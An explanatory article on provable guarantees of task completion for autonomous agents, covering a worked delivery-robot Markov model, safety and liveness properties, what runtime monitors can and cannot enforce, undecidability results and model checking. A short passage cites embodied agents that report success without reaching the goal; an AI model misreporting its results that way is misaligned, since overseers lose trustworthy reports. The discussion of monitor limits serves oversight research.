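# Provable guarantees that autonomous agents will complete complex tasks, and how they differ from measured reliability

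## What does it mean to guarantee that an agent will complete a task?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps to carry out a task. Examples include a warehouse robot and a program built on a large language model that books travel or repairs software. A provable guarantee that an agent will complete its task is a theorem from formal verification, a branch of computer science. Specialists describe the agent and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that in every case the description covers, the agent reaches its goal, or reaches it with at least a stated probability. Measured reliability is how often the agent succeeds when evaluators run it many times. Both are often expressed as percentages, which makes them easy to confuse, but the two percentages for the same agent can differ greatly even when the proof and the count of successful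 runs are both correct.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a parcel by completing three stages in order: collect it from the storeroom, take it up in the lift, and hand it over at the ward desk. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2, nothing changes (for example, because the lift is full) and the robot can try again. With probability 0.1, something irreparable happens, such as the parcel falling and breaking, and the delivery ends.

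These probabilities, together with a list of the situations the robot can be in, form a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, is to attempt the current stage and try again if nothing changed. Each run produces one course of events, such as "collected at the first try, lift full twice, lift taken, parcel handed over". A specification defines exactly which courses of events count as completing the task acceptably. Here, the stages must succeed in order and the handover must eventually take place.

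The probability of success now follows by algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot eventually gets through a given stage. It gets through at once with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 it is back exactly where it started, with probability $p$ still ahead of it. So

$$p = 0.7 + 0.2\,p, \qquad p = \frac{0.7}{0.8} = 0.875,$$

and for three stages in a row $p^3 \approx 0.67$. The robot delivers the parcel 67% of the time. That figure needs no test runs and has no error margin. It does depend on the wording of the specification, since "eventually" permits any number of retries. A hospital that wants the parcel delivered within four attempts in all gets 55% from the same robot in the same world.

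Now suppose the estimated probabilities were slightly off. In the real hospital, an attempt ends in irreparable failure with probability 0.15 and has no effect with probability 0.15. The true success rate is then $(0.7/0.85)^3$, or about 56%. The proof is still valid for its model, but the hospital loses eleven more parcels in every hundred than the model implies. A tester who watched 100 real runs would see about 56 successes, give or take 10 by chance. The relative gap grows with the length of the task. With ten stages instead of three, the success rate is 26% in the model and 14% in the real hospital.

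Such a world model is usually expressed as a Markov decision process. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it as a tuple $M = (S, \bar{s}, A, \delta, AP, L)$. $S$ is a finite set of states, $\bar{s}$ is the state in which every run starts, and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $\delta$ assigns a probability distribution over next states to each state and each action available in it. $AP$ is a set of basic facts that can appear in a specification, and $L$ lists which of them hold in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next states depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

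For the robot, $S = \{0, 1, 2, 3, \times\}$, where the number counts finished stages and $\times$ stands for a ruined delivery. The initial state is $\bar{s} = 0$, and the actions are *try* and *wait*. In states 0, 1 and 2, trying moves the robot to the next state with probability 0.7, leaves it in the same state with probability 0.2, and moves it to $\times$ with probability 0.1. Waiting leaves the state unchanged and is the only action available in states 3 and $\times$. The fact "delivered" holds in state 3. A policy $\sigma$ takes the path so far and returns a probability distribution over the available actions. Fixing $\sigma$ leaves no choices open, so "the parcel eventually arrives" has a definite probability.

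The action *wait* shows why a guarantee has to specify its policy. The highest probability of delivery under any policy is 0.67, and the lowest is zero, because the robot can wait forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a specification holds under every policy the model permits, from synthesis, which looks for one policy under which it holds. "Delivery with probability at least 0.6" fails verification here, but a policy that satisfies it is easy to synthesise. The overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports that interest in robotics has moved towards synthesis. Its examples include a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

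### Three kinds of claim about the same robot

The 67% figure comes from a theorem about a model of the agent. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many sequences of events that the model allows, each weighted by its probability. It assumes that the transition probabilities are right, that one attempt does not affect the odds of the next, and that the robot can tell whether a stage has succeeded. A hundred broken parcels in a row would be overwhelming evidence against the model, but only an error in the derivation could refute the theorem.

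*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems of this sort for an agent that must visit three goals in order on a grid, where each move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and slips sideways otherwise. Language models wrote short lists of rules for the agent, and the program PRISM computed the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. In the worked example, one list reached the second goal before the third with probability 0.793, below the required 0.8, so the system rejected it and generated another, which reached 0.822. The guarantee comes from PRISM's computation, so it does not depend on trusting the language model. The rule lists passed on about 90% of grid maps that were not used to create them, which is a measured rate of how often the guarantee could be proved.

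Even without a model of its lifts, a hospital can obtain a sampling guarantee, which is a theorem about a procedure. Suppose it runs the robot on 100 jobs drawn at random from its workload, counts 56 successes, and subtracts 12.3 percentage points to report a success rate of at least 43.7%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, ensures that this procedure overstates the true rate in at most 5% of its uses, whatever the true rate is. The 5% describes the procedure across all the samples of 100 that might have been drawn, not the probability that this particular bound is wrong. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the robot or the lifts work, but the runs must be independent and later jobs must come from the same workload as the sampled ones. If the ward moves to another building, the theorem no longer supports the reported bound. Refuting the theorem itself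 would require finding a true rate at which the procedure errs more than 5% of the time.

"The robot completed 56 of 100 deliveries" is a measured rate. As a record of those 100 runs, it assumes only that somebody counted correctly. Most readers take it as a forecast, which also assumes, without saying so, that next month will resemble the test. Next month's deliveries could prove that assumption wrong. The rate also doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks has the same mean success rate as one that fails equally often at random. If all 44 failures involved the north lift, the hospital could send the robot by the south lift tomorrow, but it would have no such fix if the failures were random.

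A single project can produce both a theorem and a measured success rate, but a higher rate need not come with a stronger guarantee. *AI Harness* (2026), a study of software that supervises language-model agents, states guarantees that hold if the model's proposals stay within specified limits. It separately reports outcomes for all runs, including those in which that condition failed. In one configuration, the software could not verify the effects of the agent's actions. Agents physically completed the task in 410 of 450 such runs (91%), a higher rate than the delivery robot's 67%, but the study classes completion in that configuration as not certifiable and offers no theorem for it.

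### What a proof consists of

A proof that an agent will complete its task requires a specification, a world model, a description of the agent, and a checker that verifies that the described agent meets the specification in the modelled world.

Specifications are harder to write than they look. Engineers commonly use temporal logic, a notation in which $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point, now or later". "First the kitchen, then the fridge" might become $\mathbf{F}(k \wedge \mathbf{F} f)$. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on verifiable robots, notes that a robot can also satisfy this formula by visiting the fridge first, as long as it returns to the fridge after the kitchen. A hospital that wants its robot never to appear at the ward without a parcel must therefore state that as a separate condition. Even a faithful formula covers only what the system records. *Proof-Carrying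 Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that the system logs as within budget, which does not establish that the service charged no further fees. In the hospital, "handed over" may mean that a pressure sensor in the tray reads zero, which does not establish that the nurse has the parcel.

The biggest assumption is that the world model matches the world. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the classic statement of this difficulty, Smith (1985) argued that a proof of correctness relates a program to a model, and that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world, where an early-warning system can mistake radar echoes from a rising moon for missiles. Smith concluded that "verification" was the wrong name for the technique. That seems too harsh, since the 67% has been verified for the model. But the division of labour that follows from his argument has held up. Quartey uses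 formal reasoning to establish properties within a model, and experiments to test how well the model corresponds to the environment.

The one-line description of the delivery robot assumes that the robot can tell whether a handover succeeded. If it mistakes a fumbled handover for a success, it will drive away, and the equation for $p$ no longer describes it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling software agents, cites a study of embodied agents by Chen and colleagues in which systems that achieved the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some had reached the goal but failed to recognise or report it, while others reported success without having reached it.

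Any reader who can solve a linear equation can check the delivery robot example. Larger models need a checking program, which should be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong result, though it may reject a right one. Arya and colleagues achieve this by having PRISM compute a lower and an upper bound on each worst-case probability and accepting a rule list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold. Soundness protects only against bad reasoning. *SpecGuard* (2026), a tool that looks for contradictions between programming tasks and their tests, grades its evidence from weakest to strongest, starting with a language model's opinion and moving through generated tests to a theorem that a proof checker has accepted. The top grade also requires a person to have compared the theorem's formal statement with the original task, which a proof checker cannot do.

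### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can do

The delivery robot's specification requires that the stages happen in order and that the parcel arrives. The first requirement is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They represent an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. If a program halts, its final state repeats forever.

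A property $P$ is a safety property if every sequence that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. "The robot never enters the ward without the parcel" fits. $P$ is a liveness property if no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever hopeless:

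$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"The parcel eventually arrives" fits this definition even though a broken parcel will never arrive, because $\beta$ ranges over every sequence of states that one could write down, including those that are impossible in the hospital. The definition only classifies requirements, so we need the world model to determine whether a given robot can still meet one.

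Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be the set of all sequences that are in $P$ or outside $\bar{P}$. The sequences in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. If $L$ were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in $\bar{P}$ but outside $P$. Removing those continuations from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which is impossible because $\bar{P}$ is the smallest.

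So any specification of a finished task says what must not happen (safety) and what must eventually happen (liveness), and the two need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that decreases as the agent works but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of stages left. For the delivery robot, this number sometimes stays the same, and it stops decreasing permanently if the parcel breaks. The best available theorem about its deliveries can therefore only give a probability of success.

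It is easy to have safety without liveness, since a robot that waits forever breaks nothing. In another configuration of *AI Harness*, which cut off the supervising software's telemetry, all 450 runs ended safely and none completed the task. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) proves, on stated assumptions about its checks and plans, that an agent never finishes with a false report of success. An agent that stalled every time and accurately reported it would still satisfy that theorem.

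The distinction matters for monitors, programs that watch an agent as it runs and step in when it is about to break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it can only observe the steps of a run and terminate it. Such a monitor observes one run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. It cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the chance that later steps will make up for it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serve that customer, but it cannot make the seller serve, because the seller may stop.

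A deadline such as "the parcel arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a violation can be detected at minute ten. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the robot, because halting a machine does not stop time, as Schneider observed of a similar rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later built this into the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. If the hospital instead limits the robot to six attempts, a monitor can enforce the limit perfectly by switching the robot off after the sixth, even if the parcel has not been delivered.

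A monitor can still make an agent more likely to complete its task, provided the agent can continue after an action is blocked. Suppose a monitor detects half of the ruinous attempts before they happen, blocks them, and lets the robot try again. In the original model, the probability of irreparable failure falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and that of "no effect" rises to 0.25, so the success probability rises from 67% to $(0.7/0.75)^3$, about 81%. A monitor that caught every ruinous attempt would raise it to 100%. The robot monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) rejects every action from the first violation onward. With a monitor like that, the delivery robot would break fewer parcels, but its success probability would stay at 67%.

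Experiments with language-model agents show the same pattern. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking actions that would silently make a task unrecoverable can raise the completion rate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents multi-step projects. With one large model, agents succeeded 84% of the time when a module told them which step was due, and 98% of the time when a gate also refused wrong steps. The gate could not help when an agent failed to take a step that was due, so blocking wrong actions does not guarantee that an agent will complete its task.

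One solution is to give the monitor more power. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reviews a line of theory in which monitors may suppress actions and insert them again later, which lets them enforce more rules. Another solution is to examine the agent before it runs. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers from the class of monitors because they can analyze all the runs a program might produce, while a monitor observes only the current one. *Soteria* (2026), a system for language-model agents, uses this second approach for rules such as "after writing a file, read it back to confirm the result". A monitor that only blocks actions cannot make the agent read the file back. *Soteria* has the agent produce a plan first, then checks before anything runs that every path through the plan that ends in acceptance includes this step.

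## Is there a general method for deciding whether an agent will succeed?

*Soteria* checks an agent's plan against a rule before anything runs. But no program can do this for every agent and task, always finishing and correctly answering whether the agent will complete the task, even when given a description of the agent, its world and its task. The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing's 1936 work showed to be unsolvable in general.

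### The halting argument

Suppose a program $D$ could solve the halting problem, meaning that for any program and input, $D$ always finishes and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program $G$ that takes a piece of code $n$ and uses $D$ to check whether $n$ halts when given its own code as input. If $D$ reports that $n$ halts, $G$ loops forever; otherwise, $G$ halts. When $G$ runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what $D$ reports, so $D$ is wrong about $G$ and cannot exist as described.

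To get from programs to agents, give the hospital robot perfect lifts and unbreakable parcels, so that it always delivers once it sets off. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and build a robot $R_{M,w}$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ in its on-board computer and sets off only when $M$ has finished. Then

$$R_{M,w}\ \text{delivers the parcel} \iff M\ \text{halts on}\ w.$$

Building the robot is a mechanical step of putting one piece of code in front of another, so a checker that was right about every robot would solve the halting problem. The argument assumes that the robot can run any program, with no limit on time or memory.

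The theorem rules out a single method for all agents, but it doesn't rule out a proof about any particular agent. Such a proof may be easy for most robots, but it is very hard for some short programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the action is a delivery instead, the robot delivers exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture remains open, with no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$.

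If $R_{M,w}$ is going to make its one delivery, an observer who waits long enough will see it happen, but no amount of waiting can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle shows that waiting does not help when the requirement covers every request. Consider a robot that, before parcel number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, stops for good if $M$ has halted by then, and otherwise delivers the parcel. It delivers every parcel exactly when $M$ runs forever. No procedure can confirm this success for every $M$ that runs forever, because running such a procedure alongside $M$ would solve the halting problem. Nor can any procedure confirm every failure, because a robot that runs $M$ to the end before each delivery fails exactly when $M$ runs forever.

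Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from deliveries to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For programs in a language that can express any computation, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties that depend on how the code looks. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example "the description has at most 100 states", which can be checked by counting the states.

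The proof uses the same construction as the robot example. We can assume that a program that runs forever and produces nothing lacks the property, because otherwise we can apply the argument to the opposite property. Let $q$ be a program that has the property. Then the program "run $M$ on $w$, then behave like $q$" has the property exactly when $M$ halts on $w$.

### What the 2026 papers add

Several papers from 2026 apply these arguments to AI agents, mostly to rules and goals rather than task completion. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to two rules, one that lets an agent access only approved programming interfaces and one that limits the refunds it may pay. Both rules are safety properties. No checker can predict for every agent whether it will break them, but a monitor can enforce the first rule by blocking each unapproved call, without needing to predict what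 the agent will do.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that simulate an arbitrary program and switch to a different goal if that program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will keep its goal forever. They infer that agents must be overseen while they operate, because complete certification in advance is impossible. This inference is sound for an overseer who must accept any agent, but a developer who needs to certify one agent can choose a design that does not simulate arbitrary programs.

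In work on agents that rewrite themselves, Gumbau Mezquita finds that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification, and concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. An agent could also accept only changes that come with a checked proof that the property will still hold. Gumbau Mezquita counts this method, called proof-carrying code, among the "structural sacrifices" that safety requires. It does restrict the agent, but a hospital robot would lose little by it.

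*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is the paper closest to the question of task completion. It defines general intelligence as performing well on tasks from a stated distribution within a stated budget of time and other resources, and argues from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify this both soundly and completely. However, if the budget caps every run at a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many tasks with known probabilities, simulating every case settles whether an agent meets the definition.

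None of these theorems shows how often an ordinary agent is hard to judge. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. A test that watched only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, while a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that random instruction sequences aren't much like a real agent's code, but the experiment suggests that hard cases are mainly ones built deliberately.

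### Time limits, restricted agents and the answer "unknown"

Whether an agent finishes within $T$ steps is decidable, because one can simulate it for $T$ steps and see. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker cannot always get the right answer sooner by reading the code. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes with time to spare, it is wrong about that program. A checker that is never wrong must therefore spend roughly $T$ steps on some programs. Pérez-Acle built such adversaries for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the checker that simulated the whole period was right about its own adversary every time.

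Real computers have finite memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so after $2^m$ steps it has either finished or begun to repeat itself. This makes every question about such a machine decidable in principle, but checking every state is impractical because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Restricting the class of agents can work better, but it is hard to tell in advance which restrictions are enough. *Bounded Loops* treats an agent's workflow as a graph of steps. If the graph may include repair steps, an algorithm can still decide whether the workflow stops, but no algorithm can decide whether every case can reach proper completion. The paper therefore proves only that its graphs stop, and leaves completion to a separate check on the result.

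The remaining option is a sound checker that may answer "unknown". *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that checking a given proof is decidable, even though no verifier is complete for arbitrary properties. The drawback is that some good agents never get a certificate. For any sound proof checker, one can construct such an agent, in this case a delivery robot. Before parcel number $n$, the robot runs the checker on the first $n$ candidate proofs of the statement "this robot delivers every parcel". If the checker accepts one of them, the robot stops permanently, and otherwise it delivers the parcel. An accepted proof would make the statement false, so a sound checker never accepts one. The robot therefore delivers every parcel, but the checker can never certify it.

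The number of useful programs a checker misses depends on the property it checks. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods settled 98.2% of them for a rule forbidding one action, but for a rule about keeping a secret, they settled only 42.6% of the programs with a known answer. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some useful programs, and programmers have to write code that it can analyze.

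Language models can also guess whether a program will stop. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested them on termination problems from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. Frontier reasoning models predicted termination almost as well as specialised analysers, but they were much worse at producing a valid proof, and their performance fell as the code got longer. A prediction without a proof is supported only by the model's past accuracy, so it offers measured reliability rather than a guarantee.

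### The cost of an answer

Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. For a fully observed Markov decision process whose states are listed one by one, computing the highest probability of reaching a goal takes time polynomial in the number of states. The single equation for $p$ in the delivery example becomes a linear program (an optimisation over linear constraints) with one unknown per state.

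The difficulty is that the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the model. A hospital model built from 30 of these facts, such as whether a certain lift is full or a certain door is locked, has $2^{30}$ states, just over a billion. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Model checking tools often avoid the worst case by exploiting regularities in the model, but they cannot do so for every model.

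So far the robot has known which state it is in. If it can't tell whether the parcel is intact, it must act on everything it has observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most researchers believe that they take more than polynomial time. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that looking only for policies with a small description makes the problem somewhat easier. Even so, computing the expected reward of one such policy is as hard as any problem in PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

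The problem becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains that even a finite set of states can have infinitely many probability distributions over it. A robot that can't see the results of its attempts revises the probabilities it assigns to the states after each attempt, possibly forever, and the search for a good enough plan may never end.

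The result depends on the probability threshold. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) notes that for ordinary partially observed processes, it is decidable whether some policy can reach a goal state. The undecidability also concerns the search for a policy. If a developer already has a policy with finitely many memory states, pairing each memory state with each state of the world gives a larger finite model with no choices left, and linear equations again give the probability of success.

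### Must language-model agents fail at complex tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* for a different limit, specific to language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To process $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, the model performs on the order of $N^2 d$ operations, whatever the text is about. In their measurements, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations for any 17-token prompt.

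Under their Theorem 1, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if its prompt, of length $N$, contains a task "of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher", where $n < N$. The one-paragraph proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, by which some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in a sufficiently smaller amount. The model therefore cannot carry out tasks that need more than $N^2 d$ operations. A corollary extends the limit to checking, so a second agent cannot in general verify the first agent's work. Articles such as Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* brought the argument to a wider public.

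The proof confuses the cost of a token with the cost of a run. $N^2 d$ operations take the model through its input once and yield one new token. An agent may write many thousands of tokens and read them back as it goes, so the length of the prompt puts no ceiling on the computation in a whole run. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this adds. They study transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models, and call the intermediate text a chain of thought. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on inputs of length $n$, then

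$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape and a read-write head, solves in about $t(n)$ steps. The tilde allows for extra logarithmic factors. The left-hand inclusion contradicts Theorem 1, since a transformer can use a cubic number of tokens to solve a problem that takes cubic time. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

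Each token in the construction records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, it adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, show that suitably wide transformers can carry out $t$ steps of a textbook algorithm in about $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens, while going through a Turing machine could take $t^2$.

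These theorems idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified attention mechanism, a modified normalisation step and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer result that transformers with softmax attention, which deployed models use, can simulate any Turing machine if their chains of thought are unlimited. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the resulting model will carry out a billion steps without an error. Unlimited chains of thought also make guarantees harder to obtain, because the halting argument applies to agents that can simulate any program.

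The time hierarchy theorem is also weaker than Sikka and Sikka need. It shows that some problems require more time, but not that any particular task does. In standard notation $O(n^3)$ is an upper bound, so even adding two numbers is a task of complexity $O(n^3)$. Theorem 1 makes sense only for tasks whose fastest possible method is at least cubic, and matrix multiplication, their example, is not such a task. The schoolbook method for two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ multiplications, but Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs only about $n^{2.81}$, and later methods have brought the exponent below 2.4. The example fails even by the paper's own count, because a prompt that spells out both matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so the model performs at least $4n^4 d$ operations on it, more than the schoolbook method requires.

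The corollary about checking has a similar gap. One can test whether $AB = C$ by choosing a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $n^2$ operations and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so twenty repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. The paper's other example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. By the paper's count, this involves comparing about $10^{17}$ routes without shortcuts, but a standard algorithm that reuses partial routes needs around 400 million steps.

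Agents can also use tools. To find the shortest paths between all pairs of 1,000 nodes, an agent can write a few lines of code and have an ordinary processor run the billion steps. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* makes this its main objection, but accepts the theorem as a true result about a single pass through the model. That reading is charitable, because Theorem 1 explicitly covers agents. Sikka and Sikka themselves concede that several language models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities".

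They also consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They intuitively doubt that these models escape the limit, and promise a more rigorous analysis later. One reason is that each step still has the same bounded complexity, while the computation it must perform may be harder. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this problem by dividing the work into steps that are each simple enough. The other reason is that the budget of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. They cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each added disc. However, a system of many language-model agents has since completed more than a million moves of the puzzle without an error.

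The token budget still limits what an agent can do. Without tools, the billion steps for the 1,000-node network would fill at least a thousand of the million-token context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention. An agent that answers at once is much more limited. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false, a transformer with no intermediate tokens, or only a logarithmic number of them, cannot decide in general whether one node of a directed graph is reachable from another. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known. In one idealised model of attention, the number of tokens needed to multiply numbers or find a median is at least proportional to the length of the input.

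So an agent with a fixed budget and no tools must fail at some tasks, like any computer with a fixed budget. It does not have to hallucinate, because it can stop and report that it has not finished.

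## How is completion proved when the agent's world can be modelled?

Despite the limits on general methods, engineers can still prove results about particular agents in worlds they can describe mathematically. The method depends on the description. If the world has finitely many states and known probabilities, a program can compute the probability of success almost exactly. If positions and speeds vary continuously, engineers can use a suitable function of the state to prove a lower bound on that probability. If the probabilities are unknown but the environment meets certain assumptions, a program can build a controller that succeeds as long as those assumptions hold.

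### Probabilistic model checking

In probabilistic model checking, a program takes a Markov decision process and a specification and computes the probability that a run meets the specification. Specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic, which has the operators $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point"), $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step") and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

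Let $c$, $l$ and $h$ stand for "parcel collected", "lift taken" and "parcel handed over". The hospital's task is then

$$(\neg l\ \mathbf{U}\ c)\ \wedge\ (\neg h\ \mathbf{U}\ l)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}\,h.$$

The first two parts follow a pattern for ordered tasks from a survey by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The third part is necessary because a robot could satisfy the first two by collecting the parcel, taking the lift and then stopping for good. Even specialists can write the wrong formula, as in one of the survey's examples, where a robot must avoid an epoxy floor. The survey gives $\neg\mathbf{G}\,\textit{epoxy}$, which only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment. The correct formula is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{epoxy}$, which requires it to stay off the epoxy at all times.

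Signal temporal logic can express deadlines and continuous quantities. For example, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,h$ can mean "handed over within ten minutes". It also gives each run a number, called its robustness, that measures the margin. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people and its closest approach is 1.3 metres, the run's robustness is 0.3. However, Tumova and colleagues explain that verification is generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, though it is generally decidable for linear temporal logic.

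A formula describes a whole run, but a Markov decision process records only its present state. The checker therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records progress on the task during the run, and pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton. In the paired model, completing the task means reaching certain states, so the checker only has to compute the probability of reaching them.

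It does this by repeated approximation. Give goal states the value 1 and hopeless states the value 0. For the worst case over all the actions $A(s)$ that a policy may take in state $s$, update the other states by

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,v_k(s').$$

The values rise towards the true probability if the other states start at 0, and fall towards it if they start at 1. For one stage of the delivery, where the robot always tries again, the rising sequence is 0.7, 0.84, 0.868, 0.8736 and the falling one is 0.9, 0.88, 0.876, 0.8752. The true value, 0.875, always lies between them, and each round reduces the gap to a fifth of its previous size.

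Computing only the lower sequence and stopping when it barely changes is risky. Suppose the lift is nearly always full, so that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0007, ruins the parcel with probability 0.0001 and otherwise changes nothing. With repeated attempts, the stage eventually succeeds 87.5% of the time. But the lower sequence begins 0, 0.0007, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would report 0.07%. The upper sequence would still be at 0.9999, and the gap between the two shows that the program stopped too early.

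The two sequences can also fail to meet. If the robot is allowed to wait forever, the worst case is zero, but the upper sequence still settles at 0.875. Tools therefore first search the model for places where the agent can stay indefinitely, and treat them separately.

### Rule lists verified map by map

The rule lists that Arya and colleagues obtained from language models show what this method can do when an agent's surroundings keep changing. Their agent visits three goals in order on a grid where a moving obstacle patrols some of the cells. Each of the agent's moves has a 0.15 probability of slipping left and the same probability of slipping right. A state consists of the agent's cell, the goals reached so far and the obstacle's position. The probability of reaching each goal without entering any goal out of turn must be at least 0.8, and the probability of avoiding the obstacle on the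 way to each goal must be at least 0.7.

A typical rule allows any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal, doesn't hit a wall and isn't "risky", meaning that the agent can't slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal. When a rule allows several moves, PRISM computes the worst case over every way of choosing among them, so the guarantee holds however the agent chooses.

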